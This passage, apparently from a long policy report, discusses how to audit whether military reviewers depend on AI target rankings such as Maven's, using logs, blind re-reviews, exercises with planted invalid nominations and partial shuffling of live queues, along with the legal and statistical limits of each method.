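| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 out of 64 to just over 30 out of 153, but this could be chance, because the difference is about 6 percentage points with a margin of error of about 11.

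Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

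It isn't clear whether the AI was running. According to the national security site Lawfare, special operators in Somalia found Maven's first software useless and disconnected it. The number of US strikes the software aided remains classified, Shabibi writes, so outsiders can't tell which strikes used it.

Airwars could therefore show that harm rose after Maven's introduction, with no sign in its data of the reduction that the technology's advocates had claimed. It couldn't show that Maven caused the rise. It also couldn't study rank dependence, because strike records contain no rejected nominations or ranks, and because the early software picked out objects in drone footage, which is a different task from ranking nominations.

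Insiders may not be much better off than outsiders. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq, which Airwars calls the first such public statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes. But the military also said it had no way of knowing whether AI had played a part in specific strikes. An organization that can't tell should fix its log before trying anything else in this section.

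### Starting with the log

With a usable log, the auditor first counts how often the order changed for reasons unrelated to merit, looking at near-ties, tier cutoffs and software updates. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's AI strategy requires adopting the most advanced models within 30 days of release, so updates may be frequent. But they can be hard to use, because a supplier may retire the old model before anyone can rerun it, and the rules may change at around the same time as the software.

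Some findings don't require changing the order. If the log shows that a target was approved before anyone opened the file, the auditor can ask about it directly.

Analyzing the log doesn't change what happens to any target. The main danger is a wrong conclusion, such as clearing a unit because there is too little data to reveal a problem, or blaming a reviewer for following the machine's ranking when the targets' merits explain the approvals.

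An analyst can test for an effect of position without seeing the secret material. The test requires a random code for each nomination and reviewer, along with the rank, screen position, tier, times and decision. The names, coordinates and intelligence can stay where they are, and someone with the right clearance can hold the key that links them to the codes. Comparing files on their evidence does require access to the intelligence, so the agencies that collected it would have to agree. If the auditor wanted to rerun old versions of the software, the supplier would have to help.

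The commander who runs the approval process would also have to agree, which is awkward because the audit examines their own staff. Nguyen and Horowitz assess a memorandum that places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. An inspector general or a congressional committee with access to secret material might still be able to insist on an audit, or at least on seeing the plan and every result.

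### Reviewing old nominations again

The old files used for blind re-review in the previous section can also be used in an experiment. Two new reviewers assess each nomination. One sees it near the top of a list, labeled "high priority", and the other sees it near the bottom, labeled "routine", with the versions assigned at random. False labels would be hard to justify on live targets, but no strike follows from decisions on these old files.

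This design suits organizations that handle few nominations. A unit that receives 20 a week would need more than two years to collect the 2,180 needed to detect a 5-point effect by shuffling a live queue. With old files, the unit can use each nomination twice and compare the two decisions directly. Here is a possible result for 600 nominations.

| Decision in the two versions | Nominations |
|---|---|
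| Approved in both | 430 |
| Rejected in both | 90 |
| Approved only when ranked high | 55 |
| Approved only when ranked low | 25 |

Rank dependence is (55 − 25) / 600, or 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 8. Two separate groups of 600 nominations with the same approval rates would give an interval from about 0 to 10. Pairing narrows the interval because the 520 nominations with the same decision in both versions add little uncertainty. The 25 nominations in the last row show that reviewers disagree for reasons besides rank, and similar disagreements probably account for many of the 55.

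The result would describe how people review targets when they know their answers have no consequences. They may read less carefully for that reason, or more carefully because they have time. They may also remember a strike, so the auditor should exclude well-known cases and the original reviewers. The auditor should tell participants that some ranks may be false, but not which ones.

A re-review could also find that an approved strike probably hit an invalid target. The organization needs to decide beforehand who would investigate, or the new reviewers may hesitate to contradict their colleagues. The plan would therefore need agreement from military lawyers, the unit that lends the reviewers, and the agencies that own the intelligence.

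### Exercises with known answers

In an exercise, the organization can invent the targets, set the time limit and change anything on the screen. It also knows which nominations are invalid because it designed them that way.

Airport security has long used test items of this kind. Software adds a picture of a fictional gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. This lets supervisors measure how often each screener catches a threat, which would be hard to do with real bags alone because so few contain one.

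The equivalent for targeting is an invalid nomination, such as a clinic presented as a headquarters, whose file contains enough evidence for a careful reader to notice the error. Some reviewers see it at the top of the queue and others at the bottom. In the earlier example of reviewers who trusted high ranks, rank dependence was 6 points overall but 30 points among invalid nominations. Detecting the overall effect takes about 640 nominations per arm, compared with 33 for the effect among invalid nominations. These figures assume a separate random draw for each nomination.

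The exercise needs to include valid nominations, since reviewers who saw only invalid ones would soon notice and reject everything. Even if only half were invalid, reviewers would probably read more suspiciously than they do at work. If one in ten were invalid, the 66 invalid test items would require 660 nominations in total, which may mean spreading the exercise over several weeks. The right proportion is uncertain because nobody knows how many invalid nominations the real queue contains.

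Test items do not belong in a live target list. If the airport software fails to identify a gun as fictional, staff search a bag for nothing, but if a military fails to withdraw a fictional target, it may attack a real place. Approved nominations can pass quickly to other systems and to allies, so one deletion might not remove every copy. Reviewers might also start to treat a strange file as a probable test instead of asking what is wrong with it.

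Exercises are also the best way to study urgent decisions. Oliverio reported concern in Congress that AI targeting outpaces human checking, and this concern applies most directly to urgent decisions. The organization can give reviewers 20 seconds in one session and ten minutes in another, then see whether their decisions depend more on rank when they have less time.

The experiments with West Point cadets and with the robot that disagreed at random, described in the section on admissions, are a poor substitute for this audit because they tested advice about a target, not the effect of moving the same nomination up or down a queue.

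An exercise needs the agreement of whoever runs the unit's training, and it takes experienced reviewers away from their work. The Senate committee's draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for realistic testing of the systems it covers, so it could be well suited to run such exercises. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

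### Shuffling part of the live queue

An exercise can't fully reproduce the pressure of real decisions. To measure how a nomination's position in the list affects real decisions, an organization could shuffle only the nominations it considers equal in priority, and wait to act on any of them until reviewers have decided on all of them.

Staff might set aside a block of 40 fixed sites from the same tier. The software draws a random order and logs it. The reviewer decides on all 40 before any go forward, and the commander then chooses the order of the approved targets. The shuffle therefore affects when the reviewer reads each file, but not the order of attack.

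At five minutes a file, the first approved target in a block of 40 waits more than three hours for the last decision. That delay may be acceptable for sites that reviewers check a day or two before a strike, but it is too long for urgent targets.

During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi reports that it killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were friends on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. Nobody could have delayed that decision until 39 others were ready to shuffle with it. Since AI reportedly helps most with unknown and moving targets, a live shuffle would cover the decisions where AI's influence is probably weakest.

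The legal objection is that the audit might remove a required precaution. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States hasn't ratified the treaty but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Changing the order of nominations within a block doesn't remove a precaution if each one keeps its full file and the same review time, but hiding information might. A warning that a hospital is next door must stay on the screen in every version, and lawyers could reasonably object to hiding a score if the score helps reviewers catch mistakes.

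The audit's findings could also create a legal problem. If the audit shows that reviewers approve invalid targets because the machine ranked them high, the organization can no longer claim to be unaware of the weakness in its checks. Some legal advisers may prefer not to run the audit for this reason, though an untested process is no better evidence that the organization did everything feasible.

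A harder objection is that the shuffle itself could get someone killed. If reviewers are more lenient at the top of the list, they may approve a nomination only because the shuffle moved it there. Another nomination loses that advantage, so the total number of approvals may not change, but the people near the newly approved target would still be in more danger.

Two reviewers reading in opposite orders, as in the English breast screening trial, would reduce this risk if both had to approve a strike. Suppose each reviewer approves 45 percent of invalid nominations at the top of the list and 15 percent at the bottom, with the difference due to position alone, and the two decide independently.

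| Order of the two reviewers | Invalid nominations both approve, top of list | Bottom of list | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 20.3% | 2.3% | 11.3% |
| Opposite | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% |

Opposite orders would prevent two-fifths of the wrong approvals at the ends of the list and almost none in the middle, where the order hardly changes. The English trial found no measurable gain in cancer detection from a similar change, so a military shouldn't count on this benefit. Still, this design is easier to defend than one that only takes measurements, because it may also protect people.

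The approving commander, military lawyers and any allies whose nominations are in the block would have to agree to a live shuffle. An ethics board might have to as well, since the reviewers are the subjects of an experiment. They should also decide in advance what result would stop the shuffle. If approvals at the top of the list start to look too lenient, someone has to re-review them before any strike.

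### How the test changes the reviewers

Any experiment on a live queue can alter the reliance it is meant to measure. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model how this could happen when judges see a risk score for some cases and not others. A judge who sees no score makes their usual decision. If a score's recommendation conflicts with that decision, the judge follows the score with probability J. Raji and Liu let J depend on what the judge has seen in the experiment so far, whereas most studies treat it as a fixed trait of the judge.

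They propose that judges may rely on the score more as they see it more often, respond less to high-risk warnings when they see too many to act on, and trust the score less after seeing it make mistakes.

A target queue could show either of the first two patterns. Suppose the machine recommends approving half of all nominations, while reviewers who don't see its recommendations would approve a quarter. Following the machine every time would raise the approval rate by 25 percentage points, so the average effect of showing its recommendations is J × 25 points. In the first row below, J is 0.2 plus 0.4 times the share of nominations with a visible recommendation. In the second row, J is 0.5 minus 0.4 times the share of nominations with a visible recommendation to approve.

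| How reviewers respond | Effect when half of the nominations show a recommendation | Effect when all do |
|---|---|---|
| More exposure, more reliance | 10 points | 15 points |
| More recommendations to approve, less reliance | 10 points | 7.5 points |

The same 10-point pilot result would be too low in one case and too high in the other. Raji and Liu prove both claims in general.

In simulations based on the Dane County bail data, giving some simulated judges more scores than others changed the measured effect by as much as tenfold for one group of defendants but barely changed it for another. The simulated judges behaved according to the models' assumptions, so these results show how inaccurate an estimate could be but don't show how real judges respond.

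The permutation test from the previous section might not reveal the problem. It reshuffles which cases had a score but keeps the overall share of cases with a score the same, and in these models that share changes how the judge decides. Raji and Liu therefore doubt that such a test could rule out these effects in Dane County.

They suggest varying the share between decision-makers, so that some see the score on every case and others on none. This takes many more reviewers. If each reviewer decides 200 nominations and decisions by the same person are correlated at 0.02, detecting a fall from 80 to 75 percent requires 28 reviewers in each arm. A military with 20 reviewers could instead run two small pilots, hiding scores in a tenth of sessions and then in half of them, to see whether the effect changes noticeably.

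Reviewers who learn that the machine's order is often shuffled have less reason to trust it. Shuffling one block in ten would reduce trust less than shuffling one in two, but would collect data five times as slowly. Feedback on test items could also reduce trust, because each revealed mistake is a reason to doubt the machine. That may be good training, but the auditor should measure reliance before giving the feedback.

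Reviewers may also read more carefully because they know they are being watched. Secret experiments on staff would be hard to justify, so the organization could announce that it sometimes varies the order without saying when. It can then compare review times with the log from before the announcement. If the typical review went from 90 seconds to 200, the audit is measuring how reviewers behave when watched, and their earlier dependence on rank remains unknown. A permanent program partly avoids this problem because being watched becomes part of the normal job, and any improvement is worth keeping.

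### Why zero rank dependence doesn't clear a process

A reviewer who approves every nomination has a rank dependence of zero, as the first section noted, but may never have opened a file.

Very high approval rates hide rank dependence. If a reviewer approves 97 percent of a shuffled queue, the approval rates of its top and bottom halves can differ by at most 6 percentage points, with 100 percent approved in the top half and 94 percent in the bottom. A gap of only 4 points means approval rates of 99 and 95 percent, so rejection is five times as likely in the bottom half. An auditor should report the rejection rates as well as the gap.

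Reviewers can also depend on the machine without depending on its ranking. If they approve a target simply because it is on the list, as some reportedly did with Lavender, changing its rank won't reveal that. An exercise could test for this by attributing the same nominations to the machine in some cases and to a human analyst in others. Changing the rank also won't reveal errors in a summary the machine writes, because even a conscientious reviewer who reads only that summary will make the same mistake wherever the target is ranked.

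Test items can expose blanket approval. A reviewer who approves all 30 invalid nominations in an exercise has failed, regardless of how rank affected the decisions. Passing is less conclusive, because a reviewer who correctly rejects all 30 might still wrongly approve up to about one in ten invalid nominations of the same kind. Real mistakes may also be harder to spot than the ones the organization thought to invent.
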